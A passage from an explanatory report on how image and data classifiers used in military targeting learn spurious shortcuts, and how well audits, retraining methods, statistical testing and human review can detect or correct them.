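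The maps also marked the tag when the model ignored it. On the hand X-rays, normal models' maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal. On the dog photographs, the gradient map scored 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the model with the shortcut, so an auditor using gradients could easily have reported that the normal model used the shortcut.

A map can't mark a tag on an image that has none, so the researchers checked whether the two models' maps differed in some other way on ordinary images. They concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. Their figures leave some room for doubt, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or barely more than weak on the paper's scale. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown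 shortcuts. But an auditor usually has only one model and no normal version to compare it with.

### Concept probes and sparse autoencoders

An auditor can use a concept probe to test for a cue they suspect. The 2022 study used TCAV, a well-known probe. The auditor collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that don't, and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them. TCAV then calculates the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the class's score. This measures whether the output is sensitive to the concept, not just whether the network represents it.

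When the researchers tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the maps. When they probed only for concepts a doctor would consider relevant, they could not tell the model with the shortcut from the normal one.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw only the classifier's answers. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training images that had most influenced an answer. The table gives the median rating of a classifier that relied on a planted signal.

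| What participants saw | No warning about shortcuts | Warning about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made participants more doubtful, since every median rating was lower with an explanation than without one. But only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the classifier. A warning alone didn't help, since participants who were warned but saw no explanations gave the classifier with the shortcut a higher median rating (4) than the normal one (3).

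A probe can test only the concepts that an auditor thinks of. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts without the auditor having to list them first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few components chosen from thousands. Many components respond to something a person can name. The auditor looks at the images that activate a component most strongly, gives it a name such as "dark vest", then switches it off and measures how the model's output changes.

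The rewriting into components is never exact, so a cue may be missing or split between several of them. Naming the components is also guesswork. A component that responds to any dark fabric could be mistaken for a vest detector if all the images the auditor looked at showed vests. Switching the component off would show that it affects the output, but not that the name is right.

### Grouping explanations to find odd strategies

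In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Steinmann and colleagues recount that the horse was reading its questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when it couldn't see a face.

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network and an older type of classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. Both models recognised horses accurately in the usual test. Attribution maps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied on the lower left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there that named their source.

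The researchers then tested this explanation. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's response but barely affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse". These tests are much stronger evidence than the maps because they changed only the tag.

Examining maps one by one is slow, so the team developed SpRAy, which sorts them into groups automatically. It found four groups for the horse pictures. The older classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A person still had to look at each group and decide whether the strategy was sensible.

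SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they looked through maps from all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so software had added margins to those that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures these margins were mostly plain blue, because they continued the sky, and the network had learned to use them to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the software filled the margins strongly affected the network's output.

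A strategy forms a recognisable group only if enough images share it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy on small datasets where nearly all examples followed the spurious correlation. They report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. The invented vest data would be hard for SpRAy because only 25 of the 500 civilian images show a dark vest.

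Maps also mark only locations, which is a problem for any method that sorts maps. If one model used the colour of a vest and another used its shape, their maps would mark the same part of the picture. Some cues have no particular location. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so a map of that network might have marked nothing that looked suspicious.

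### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can be no better than guessing at certain questions. SHAP uses Shapley values, as the radar tests did. The proof covers every method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the features' values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. Linearity means that if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature must get the value that its own function would give it.

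For example, suppose two models each use a single feature, the darkness of a man's vest, from 0 (white) to 1 (black). The baseline is a white vest, and the vest in the image has a darkness of 0.8. The first model's output rises from 10% for a white vest to 90% at a darkness of 0.5 and stays there. Completeness gives the vest a value of 80 percentage points, although making the vest slightly lighter or darker would not change the output. The second model's output rises from 10% for a white vest to 90% at a darkness of 0.4, then falls back to 10% at 0.8. Here the vest's value is zero, although making the vest 0.05 lighter would double the output to 20%.

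Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution value a feature might receive and any model behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both. An auditor who sees only the attribution values therefore can't tell whether small changes in a feature would affect the output. No test based only on those values can guarantee a detection rate higher than its worst false-alarm rate, so no such test has a better guarantee than tossing a coin.

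The theorem applies only if the family of possible models is flexible enough to include cases like the second vest model, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of linear models. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the range of changes the auditor is asking about. In the one-feature example, the values correctly give the effect of replacing the vest with a white one, because that is the baseline. The theorem describes only the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the networks people actually train are this misleading.

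To check that, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tables of data and three collections of small images, then used each method to identify which features, when changed, made the output vary most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests covered only single pixels, whereas an auditor wants to know about a tag or a vest that covers many pixels.

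*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on ranking correlated features. Suppose two training runs on the same images produce equally accurate models, but one relies more on vests and the other more on boots. Any single ranking of vests and boots will be wrong about one of the models. Avoiding that error means either changing the ranking between runs or leaving the two features unranked. This is less of a problem for an auditor judging one finished model, because the ranking only has to be right about that model. But if the vendor retrains the model, even on the same images, the audit may no longer apply.

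Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and then running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test for reliance on a watermark of ten pixels. The test would detect more than 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how quickly the output can change. By their formula, a single pixel would need only five runs, but the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could search a whole photograph this way. An auditor has to choose meaningful changes to test, such as removing a vest.

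### Changing one thing in the picture

For an armed man in a dark vest, the vest model outputs 99% for "fighter". Editing out the rifle lowers this to 81%, and the label stays the same. Editing out the vest instead lowers it to 30%, and the label changes. With these two edits, an auditor who sees only the model's outputs can tell that this man's label depends on the vest.

LANCE, a method from Viraj Prabhu and colleagues at Georgia Tech, automates such edits. The university's *Stress Test Method Detects When Object Recognition Models are Using Shortcuts* (2023) describes how it works. A program writes a caption for a test image, such as "person riding a bicycle". A language model changes one element, for example "riding" to "carrying". An image generator then edits the picture to match the new caption, keeping the rest the same, and the auditor compares the classifier's answers for the two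 images.

Prabhu tested well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that they recognised seat belts less accurately when he moved the belts from cars to buses. The classifiers also associated dog sleds almost exclusively with huskies, and sometimes used the weather in the background to classify an object. These examples show what the method can find, but not how many shortcuts it misses.

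Prabhu says that if an edit to the image changes the model's answer, the model is probably relying on a spurious correlation. That follows only if the edit changes nothing else in the image and doesn't change the correct answer. Image generators also learn from photographs, so they can have the same associations as the classifier. If a generator's training photographs mostly show vests on armed men, removing the vest may also blur the rifle, and the auditor would attribute the changed answer to the missing vest instead of the blurred rifle. Filming the same volunteers with and without a vest avoids this problem, but it costs more and covers fewer cues.

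### Automatic searches for shortcuts

Before auditors can test a feature by editing it, they need to choose which feature to test, and several recent projects use language models to suggest candidates. SpurLens, a 2025 tool by Hosseini and colleagues, looks for misleading cues in models that process images and text together. As Ravuru and Srivastava describe it, the tool compares a model's accuracy on images that contain a cue with its accuracy on images that don't. They point out that this measures a correlation and doesn't prove that the cue caused the difference, since pictures with hills, for example, may also have better light.

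UNMASK adds a causal test for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a given text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites some texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and UNMASK checks whether the classifier's output for the associated label falls.

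This process produced ten patterns from the sentence pairs. Removing a pattern affected the output of BERT, an older language model, in nine of the ten cases, and the output of RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, in six. One pattern increased the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it, so an auditor can't tell from the data alone which patterns a model uses as shortcuts.

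The test confirmed nine out of ten suspected shortcuts, but nobody can calculate what share of BERT's shortcuts UNMASK found without a full list of them. A test on online comments comes closer to measuring that share. The dataset marks eight social identities that toxic comments often mention, and UNMASK found patterns for six of them without seeing those marks, missing only "male" and "female".

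The rewriting was fairly reliable, since 94 of the 100 rewritten texts that the researchers checked still deserved their original label. But UNMASK can only find features that fit a simple true-or-false rule, so it misses things like topic and writing style. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that a rewrite can't keep every other property of a text the same. An equivalent for drone footage would need one program to reliably recognise vests, hills and compression marks, and another to remove them.

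In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted a known set of shortcuts by training classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They then tested each classifier on recordings without the second sound. Performance fell significantly for four of the five pairs, so those classifiers had learned the shortcut. The fifth classifier, trained on recordings of dogs with clocks in the background, had not.

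Their pipeline silences short stretches of a recording to find out which ones matter to the classifier. Six audio models describe those stretches in words, and a language model summarises the descriptions of 30 recordings per class. A concept counts only if descriptions from at least three of the six models support it. The pipeline identified that the classifier relied on laughter for the label "applause", male speech for "car" and speech for "liquid". For birds recorded in wind, it reported only "Continuous Sound". For the dog recordings, it correctly reported no clock.

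The pipeline named three of the four shortcuts, which is encouraging, but four are too few to estimate a hit rate. It also produced some false leads, such as listing "Explosion" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter, apparently because the audio models misidentified the clapping. It missed wind, which was a diffuse background, like the blur that the maps and TCAV failed to detect. Haze, dust or the grain of a particular sensor would be similar cues in military footage.

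### What an outside auditor of a weapon would lack

In all these tests, the researchers had the model or could run it as often as they liked, and most also had its training data. An outside auditor of a targeting system may have no access to either the model or the data. The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based maps | Internal calculations | Images that contain the cue |
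| LIME | Many outputs | Images that contain the cue |
| Grouping of maps (SpRAy) | Internal calculations | Many images that share each strategy |
| Ranking of influential training images | Internal calculations | The training data |
| Concept probes | Internal activity | Example images of each suspected cue |
| Sparse autoencoders | Internal activity | A very large number of images |
| Edits | A few outputs for each edit | A suspected cue and a realistic way to change it |

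An auditor who had the model would still be hampered if its training data were classified. Lapuschkin and colleagues understood why their classifier focused on a corner of the horse photographs only because they could look through them and see the tags. If an auditor found that a military classifier focused on a corner of the frame, they could not tell without the training footage whether that corner had contained a camera's serial number, a timestamp or nothing.

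Vendors may withhold a model's internal calculations to protect trade secrets, and armies may withhold them to protect their methods. Auditors can then use only methods that rely on the model's outputs. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of British police software, for example, showed who gets false matches but not which features of a face produced them. An army also has a reason to keep the results of an audit secret, because an enemy who knew that a model relied on vests could stop wearing them.

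Edits are the most promising of these methods, but they work less well if the system outputs only a label. In the vest example, an auditor who saw only the label "fighter" before and after removing the rifle would conclude that the rifle made no difference. Realistic edits are also harder to make for images from military sensors, because most image generators were trained on ordinary photographs and may produce poor infrared or radar images.

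An auditor can test whether a model relies on a particular cue without knowing who is a fighter. Taking off a vest doesn't change a man's status, so if it changes his label, the model relies on the vest. The auditor could run this test with volunteers at home. The auditor can't measure how often the system will mislabel people in its next war, because nobody has labelled images of those people. Choosing which cues to test is also harder than running the test, since the cue that matters may be a farming tool or a style of dress that the auditor has never seen. People who know the region could suggest some of these cues, but they wouldn't think of marks that the sensor itself leaves on images.

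An auditor could run a similar test on models that use phone records, by changing the number of SIM swaps in a record and running the model again. The rest of the record would have to stay plausible. For example, an auditor who reduces how much a person travels should also reduce the number of phone masts that person connects to. But finding that the model relies on travel would not show whether this is a mistake, because the records may contain no better sign of membership.

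## Can retraining or better data remove the reliance?

A developer who learns that a model relies on dark vests can retrain it to rely on them less, or change its training images. Both remedies work best when the developer already knows the superficial feature and which training images show it.

### Giving the exceptions more weight

The vest data contain four groups: 475 fighters in vests, 25 fighters without them, 25 civilians in vests and 475 civilians without them. With reweighting, the developer makes each image in the two small groups count 19 times, so every group has the same total weight. The vest then no longer helps predict the label, and the best model uses only the rifle. Accuracy on images like the original ones falls from 95% to 85%, but worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 80%.

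This would also help the army that screens 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters. If rifles and similar objects are as common among fighters and among civilians as they were in training, the new model flags 80 fighters and 990 civilians. The vest model flagged 95 fighters and 2,970 civilians, so the new one produces two-thirds fewer false positives. But 93% of the people it flags are still civilians, because fighters are rare and some civilians carry long tools.

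Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-served group, which Ye and colleagues define as the largest of the groups' average losses:

worst-group loss = max(L₁, L₂, …, L_G)

where G is the number of groups and L₁ is the average loss on images in the first group. In the vest example, the model that uses both cues has an average loss of 0.14, but its loss on civilians in vests is about 2.0. A model that uses only the rifle has an average loss of 0.42 and a worst-group loss of about 0.44. Ordinary training therefore favours the first model and Group DRO the second.

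At each step, Group DRO measures every group's loss and increases the weight of the groups with high loss. This stops working if a large network memorises the small groups, because their training loss then falls almost to zero and the algorithm has nothing to correct. Delzer and Bender explain that developers therefore combine Group DRO with a strong penalty on large network weights and stop training early. Developers can also add a term to each group's loss that is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. This term is about 4.4 times as large for a group of 25 images as for a group of 475.

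Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, which here means recording who wears a vest. An annotator could record that, but could not label a compression mark that nobody has noticed.

### Training again on the first model's mistakes

A method called Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't require the developer to label who wears a vest. The developer trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model with more weight on the training images the first got wrong. If the first model has learned the vest rule, it gets exactly the 50 exceptions wrong.

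JTT depends on the first model misclassifying the exceptions. If that model trains for too long, it may memorise them and make no mistakes. Wrong labels also cause problems. If analysts mistakenly labelled ten civilians without vests as fighters, the first model would correctly classify them as civilians, but JTT would count these answers as mistakes and give the wrong labels extra weight.

### Retraining only the last layer

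Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only a network's last layer, which uses the features extracted by the earlier layers to compute a score for each label. It assumes that the earlier layers can already detect the rifle and that the last layer gives the vest too much weight. The developer retrains the last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

This is quick, but the smallest group limits the size of the set. The vest data would provide 25 images per group, or 100 in all. DFR also works better with images the network did not see in training, so a developer with few exceptions has to decide whether to use them in the first round of training or save them for the second.

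### Looking for what stays the same

Invariance methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, train a model on data from several environments, for example footage from different campaigns, and push it towards features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. If 95% of the people in vests are fighters in footage from one valley but only 60% in footage from another, while 89% of the people with rifles are fighters in both, an invariance method would push the model towards using the rifle rather than the vest.

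Comparing the two valleys wouldn't help if vests predicted the label equally well in both, as they might if the same analysts had labelled both sets of footage. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *MiMu* that methods that compare environments depend heavily on someone defining those environments in advance. Some methods try to infer the environments from the data, but these need assumptions about how a model learns its shortcuts.

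### What happens with very few exceptions

Many earlier tests of these remedies had hundreds of images in the rare groups, but Delzer and Bender used far fewer for most of their models. They built sets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation, which is used to choose between versions of a model. In the first three tasks in the table, the superficial feature matched the label in 98% of the images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. The follicle data, from a real medical collection, had a weaker correlation and at least 93 training images per group.

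The study also included two newer methods. RR-ClArC finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to the superficial feature, much as a concept probe does, and penalises the model for responding to it. CFKD adds generated images to the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images. Every method except CFKD had correct group labels.

| Task | Superficial feature | Before | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
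|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Smile | Strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

DFR and Group DRO brought almost no improvement on blond hair. The network already labelled every training image correctly, including the exceptions, so there was little error to learn from. The comparison also disadvantaged both methods. To give every method the same starting point, the researchers applied Group DRO to a model that was already trained, although developers normally use it from the start of training. For the same reason, they took DFR's images from the original training set. On the follicles, where there were more exceptions, all four methods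 raised worst-group accuracy by about 19 to 23 percentage points.

Two validation images per rare group are also too few for choosing a model. A version that classifies 40% of a group correctly has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets both right. Delzer and Bender saw this problem in practice when versions with nearly the same validation score sometimes performed very differently on new images.

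The results were mostly worse when the researchers repeated the tests with labels derived from SpRAy's groups of attribution maps instead of correct group labels. RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on the follicles fell to 45.8%, lower than before the correction. For blond hair, SpRAy produced no usable labels.

Even a method that trains without group labels may need them for validation. A developer using JTT must choose how long to train the first model, and can compare the options by worst-group accuracy only if some images have group labels. These remedies are therefore much better suited to a shortcut that an audit has already found than to one nobody suspects.

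### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Each of these tests corrected for only one superficial feature, but a real image contains many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested two at once in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). They built a dataset, UrbanCars, by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding another object beside each car. The classifier has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of the urban cars appear on an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% appear beside an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars mostly appear on forest or field roads and beside animals such as cows.

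The two correlations are independent, so both cues match the car in 90.25% of the training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on new images, calculated from the study's overall accuracies and accuracy gaps. The overall figure weights each group by its share of the training images.

| Training method | Overall | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
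|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 95.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 94.6% | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |

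When both the background and the object were labelled, Group DRO raised accuracy on the hardest images from 28.4% to 75.2%. When only the background was labelled, the network handled unusual backgrounds better but unusual objects much worse. The object still predicted the label 95% of the time, so the network could rely on the object instead. A developer who tested only for reliance on the background would have concluded that the correction worked.

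JTT had the same problem, and the shortcut it strengthened depended on when the first model stopped training. After one pass through the images, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The model's mistakes therefore mostly reflect reliance on the background after one pass, and reflect more reliance on the object after two.

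The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did best, with 90.8% accuracy when both cues were unusual. It trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, such as one for swapped backgrounds and another for swapped objects. A further layer estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the others accordingly. The developer doesn't have to label each image but must know both cues and be able to alter them. The test changed only those two cues, so it doesn't show how the method would handle a third.

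If the fighters in a military training set wear both dark vests and dark boots, correcting for the vests could make a model rely more on the boots. The corrected model can still be better overall, since every corrected network in the table did better than the ordinary one when both cues were unusual. The danger depends on which cue remains. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, transformers relied more heavily on backgrounds than on watermarks, so removing the watermark could leave a model relying on the background, the more harmful cue.

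### Have large pretrained models reduced the problem?

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately put in the data. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test images, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

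CLIP, an early vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, did much better, with accuracy falling by only 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the version. But the watermark still made it 12 to 16 points better at recognising cartons. Collecting more images from the web doesn't remove a correlation that those images also contain. One of the web collections used to train CLIP, which has versions of 400 million to 2 billion images, also includes watermarked cartons.

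Other pretrained models improved on one cue and got worse on another. One network was pretrained on 3.6 billion images, and the researchers then trained a new last layer. Its accuracy fell by 10.4 points when backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class, compared with 5.4 points for an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

These 2023 results are too old to show how much current models depend on such cues. Zhao and colleagues still found reliance on backgrounds and watermarks in 2025. The calibration tests by Roschewitz and colleagues don't show which features a model uses. Delzer and Bender's 2026 study doesn't cover pretrained models, because all its networks started from random weights.

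Broad pretraining probably reduces a model's reliance on common cues such as everyday backgrounds. But if a developer then adapts the model to 1,000 infrared images in which vests predict the label, it can learn to rely on vests.

### What balanced data can and cannot do

New photographs would add other civilians in other vests, while reweighting only repeats the same 25. To balance the vest data without discarding any images, the developer would need 450 more images of civilians in vests and 450 more of fighters without them. These may be hard to find, particularly if analysts have been using vests to identify fighters.

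Discarding images is easier but wastes data. On UrbanCars, shrinking every group to match the smallest one raised accuracy on images with both cues unusual from 28.4% to 64.8%, but reduced overall accuracy from 97.6% to 71.1%. Smaller sets also make accidental correlations more likely. When Delzer and Bender drew small samples of tissue images, a black bar that covered part of some images happened to appear only in those of healthy tissue. In their small sample of celebrity photographs, SpRAy often grouped the images by background colour instead of gender, which suggests that background colour had come to predict hair colour.

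Balancing the training data for one feature doesn't balance it for the others. If all the new pictures of civilians in vests came from one market, the model could learn to treat market stalls as a sign that someone is a civilian. Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups to balance, so ten cues and two labels make 2,048 groups. At 25 images each, that is 51,200 images, and some combinations may rarely occur.

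A developer can avoid some of this reliance by planning the filming. If a drone films volunteers with and without rifles on the same ground, on the same days and with the same sensor, terrain, weather and sensor marks can't predict the label, even if nobody identified them beforehand. This works for rifles because the developer can choose who carries one, but a developer can't assign people to be fighters or civilians.

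### Generated images and their artefacts

When real exceptions are scarce, a developer can generate them. In CFKD, an image generator alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. For the vest model, the generator might remove a fighter's vest, changing the model's answer to "civilian". A picture of a fighter without a vest would then be added to the training set.

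CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged across groups on six of Delzer and Bender's nine datasets. But Bender helped develop the method, and the teacher in these tests was a model trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods didn't have. On a second version of the cancer dataset, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't determine why, because they lacked the medical expertise to judge whether the generated tissue was realistic.

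Generated images can introduce superficial features of their own. Suppose a developer has no pictures of fighters in cities and generates some. If the generator leaves an unnaturally smooth texture, that texture will appear only in pictures of fighters, and the model may learn to identify fighters by it. Generating images of both classes in similar numbers would reduce this risk if the generator leaves the same traces on both.

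Simpler changes to training images can also increase the reliance. CutMix, a common technique that replaces part of one training image with a piece of another, raised the accuracy lost to unusual backgrounds on UrbanCars from 15.3 to 45.0 percentage points. On ImageNet, changing the texture of training images made a network rely less on texture but more on the carton watermark, which remained visible.

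### The privacy cost of representative data

Bruun and Bo recommend representative data but warn that the more closely data fit a particular context, the more information an army has to collect about the local population. This can expand surveillance and infringe people's privacy.

Data collection may also have to continue throughout a war, because the original training data can go out of date. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* gives the examples of a growing number of people with disabilities and changes in how civilians move. The report concludes that developers can't remove bias entirely, but they can limit its consequences.

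Some armies may already be gathering such data for other reasons. Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, told a June meeting on military AI that developers now train military tools on all kinds of data. It said that collecting facial images from targeted populations during occupations and military actions is part of this trend. Better coverage of a population can reduce false matches among its members, but it also makes them easier to track.

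Some errors take more surveillance to correct than others. A developer can teach a detector to recognise wheelchairs by filming volunteers far from any war. The volunteers could also wear local clothes, if the developer knows what those are. But normal phone use in a war zone can't be staged, so training a model to classify people by their calls and journeys requires records of how civilians there actually live, and most of those records would be about people whom nobody suspects.

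### When there is no true label to balance

All these remedies assume that the training labels are mostly right, which may be false for phone records. In the invented armed group, analysts had labeled 180 people who travel and 20 who stay in their villages as members. A developer could make each of the 20 count nine times, so that travel no longer predicts membership. But if five of the 20 aren't members and the other labels are correct, reweighting raises the share of wrong labels among the supposed members from 2.5% to 12.5%.

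The model would also learn whatever else the 20 have in common. If analysts found them because they often called the members who travel, the model would treat such calls as the new sign of membership, and the travelling members' relatives would match it because they call often too. Worst-group accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because the developer would calculate it from the same analysts' labels.

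A proxy is easier to correct when someone can check what it stands for. SIPRI describes a system that uses phone activity to estimate whether civilians are present, and therefore misses people without phones. A developer could count the people in a sample of villages and correct the estimate, but no one can count the secret members of an armed group in a comparable way. Captured documents or court findings could provide better labels, but mainly for people whose group kept records or whom the authorities caught, and those people may differ from the rest. If a developer instead removed every proxy from the phone records, the model would have no information left for classifying people.

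## Can testing, human review and legal duties catch the errors?

Armed forces that can't remove every shortcut from a classifier have other ways to catch its errors. They can test the system before using it, have people check its output, and ask lawyers whether its use would be lawful.

### Zero errors in 300 trials

Suppose an army shows a classifier 300 civilians, and it labels none of them a fighter. That sounds like a false-positive rate of zero, but a system that makes occasional mistakes could also pass by luck. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no false positives is

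(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an army tests a system in 300 independent trials and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but it can't claim a much lower rate. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 error-free trials is 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of error-free trials.

A false positive rate of 1% would still flag 99 of the 9,900 civilians in the screening example. If the system also flagged 95 fighters, about half of the people it flagged would be civilians. The army would need about 3,000 trials without an error to lower the limit to 0.1%, and a system with that rate would still flag about ten civilians.

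The trials also have to be independent. If the army uses 300 frames of ten people, and the system gives the same answer for every frame of the same person, the test amounts to only ten trials, and the true error rate could be as high as 26% even if the system makes no errors. Results for small groups are also uncertain. If only 15 of the 300 civilians wear a dark vest, the true error rate among people in vests could be as high as 18% even if the system classifies all 15 correctly.

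### Testing on the wrong people

These limits apply only to people like those in the test. If the analysts removed the civilians in dark vests from the collection and the army drew its test images from the rest, the vest model could pass 300 or 3 million trials without a false positive, but it would still flag 30% of the civilians in the screening example.

More trials reduce only the uncertainty from chance, and the narrower margin of error can make a test result look more trustworthy than it is.

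A better test would use people from the place where the army will use the system, or deliberately include unusual combinations, such as civilians in vests. Measuring false positives is easier than measuring missed fighters because it requires only known civilians. These can be volunteers if they can dress, work and move like the local people.

An army could also run the system in the region for a few weeks without acting on its output, and have analysts investigate a sample of the flagged people by other means. This would test the system on the real population. But the analysts could be wrong too, and the army would have to put many civilians under surveillance.

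Test results also go out of date when civilians change their clothes with the seasons or the developer retrains the model, so someone has to keep checking the system after the army starts using it.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were building military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage such monitoring, but they are set out in a memo and are not binding. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the guidelines.

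Ten projects is a small sample of more than 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign because it shows that those teams had looked. Staffing is a clearer problem, since the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten approved posts as of February.

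### When a person has to approve the target

Human review, the usual answer to doubts about testing, is vulnerable to automation bias, which the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* defines as people's tendency to trust machines too much. The article distinguishes this from interpretation bias, where the operator misunderstands the output, as in UNIDIR's example of the misread uncertainty score.

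In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. They gave people a simulated flight task, and gave some of them a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better at monitoring. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when instruments that were always right contradicted it.

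In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for trained analysts, but it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make reviewers worse.

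In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed the two men on board. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, because its descent matched very broad criteria. People had written those criteria, so this was not a learned shortcut, but the descent misled the system much as a vest would. The crew approved the shot without catching the mistake, since they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

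Manson's book on Project Maven describes an officer who approved the software's detections in quick succession. Speed alone doesn't show that he was careless, because people can recognise a tank in a clear picture within a second. The same speed would be more worrying if he had to judge whether a man was a fighter.

Even careful review may leave many errors if the system produces enough of them. If reviewers examined the 3,065 people whom the vest model flagged, rejected nine out of ten of the civilians and approved every fighter, they would still approve 297 civilians along with the 95 fighters. That rejection rate is also optimistic, because reviewers who see the same picture as the model, and who also associate dark vests with fighters, will tend to make the same mistakes. They need information that the model didn't use. In the reported checks on Lavender's output, officers mostly confirmed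 only that the target was male.

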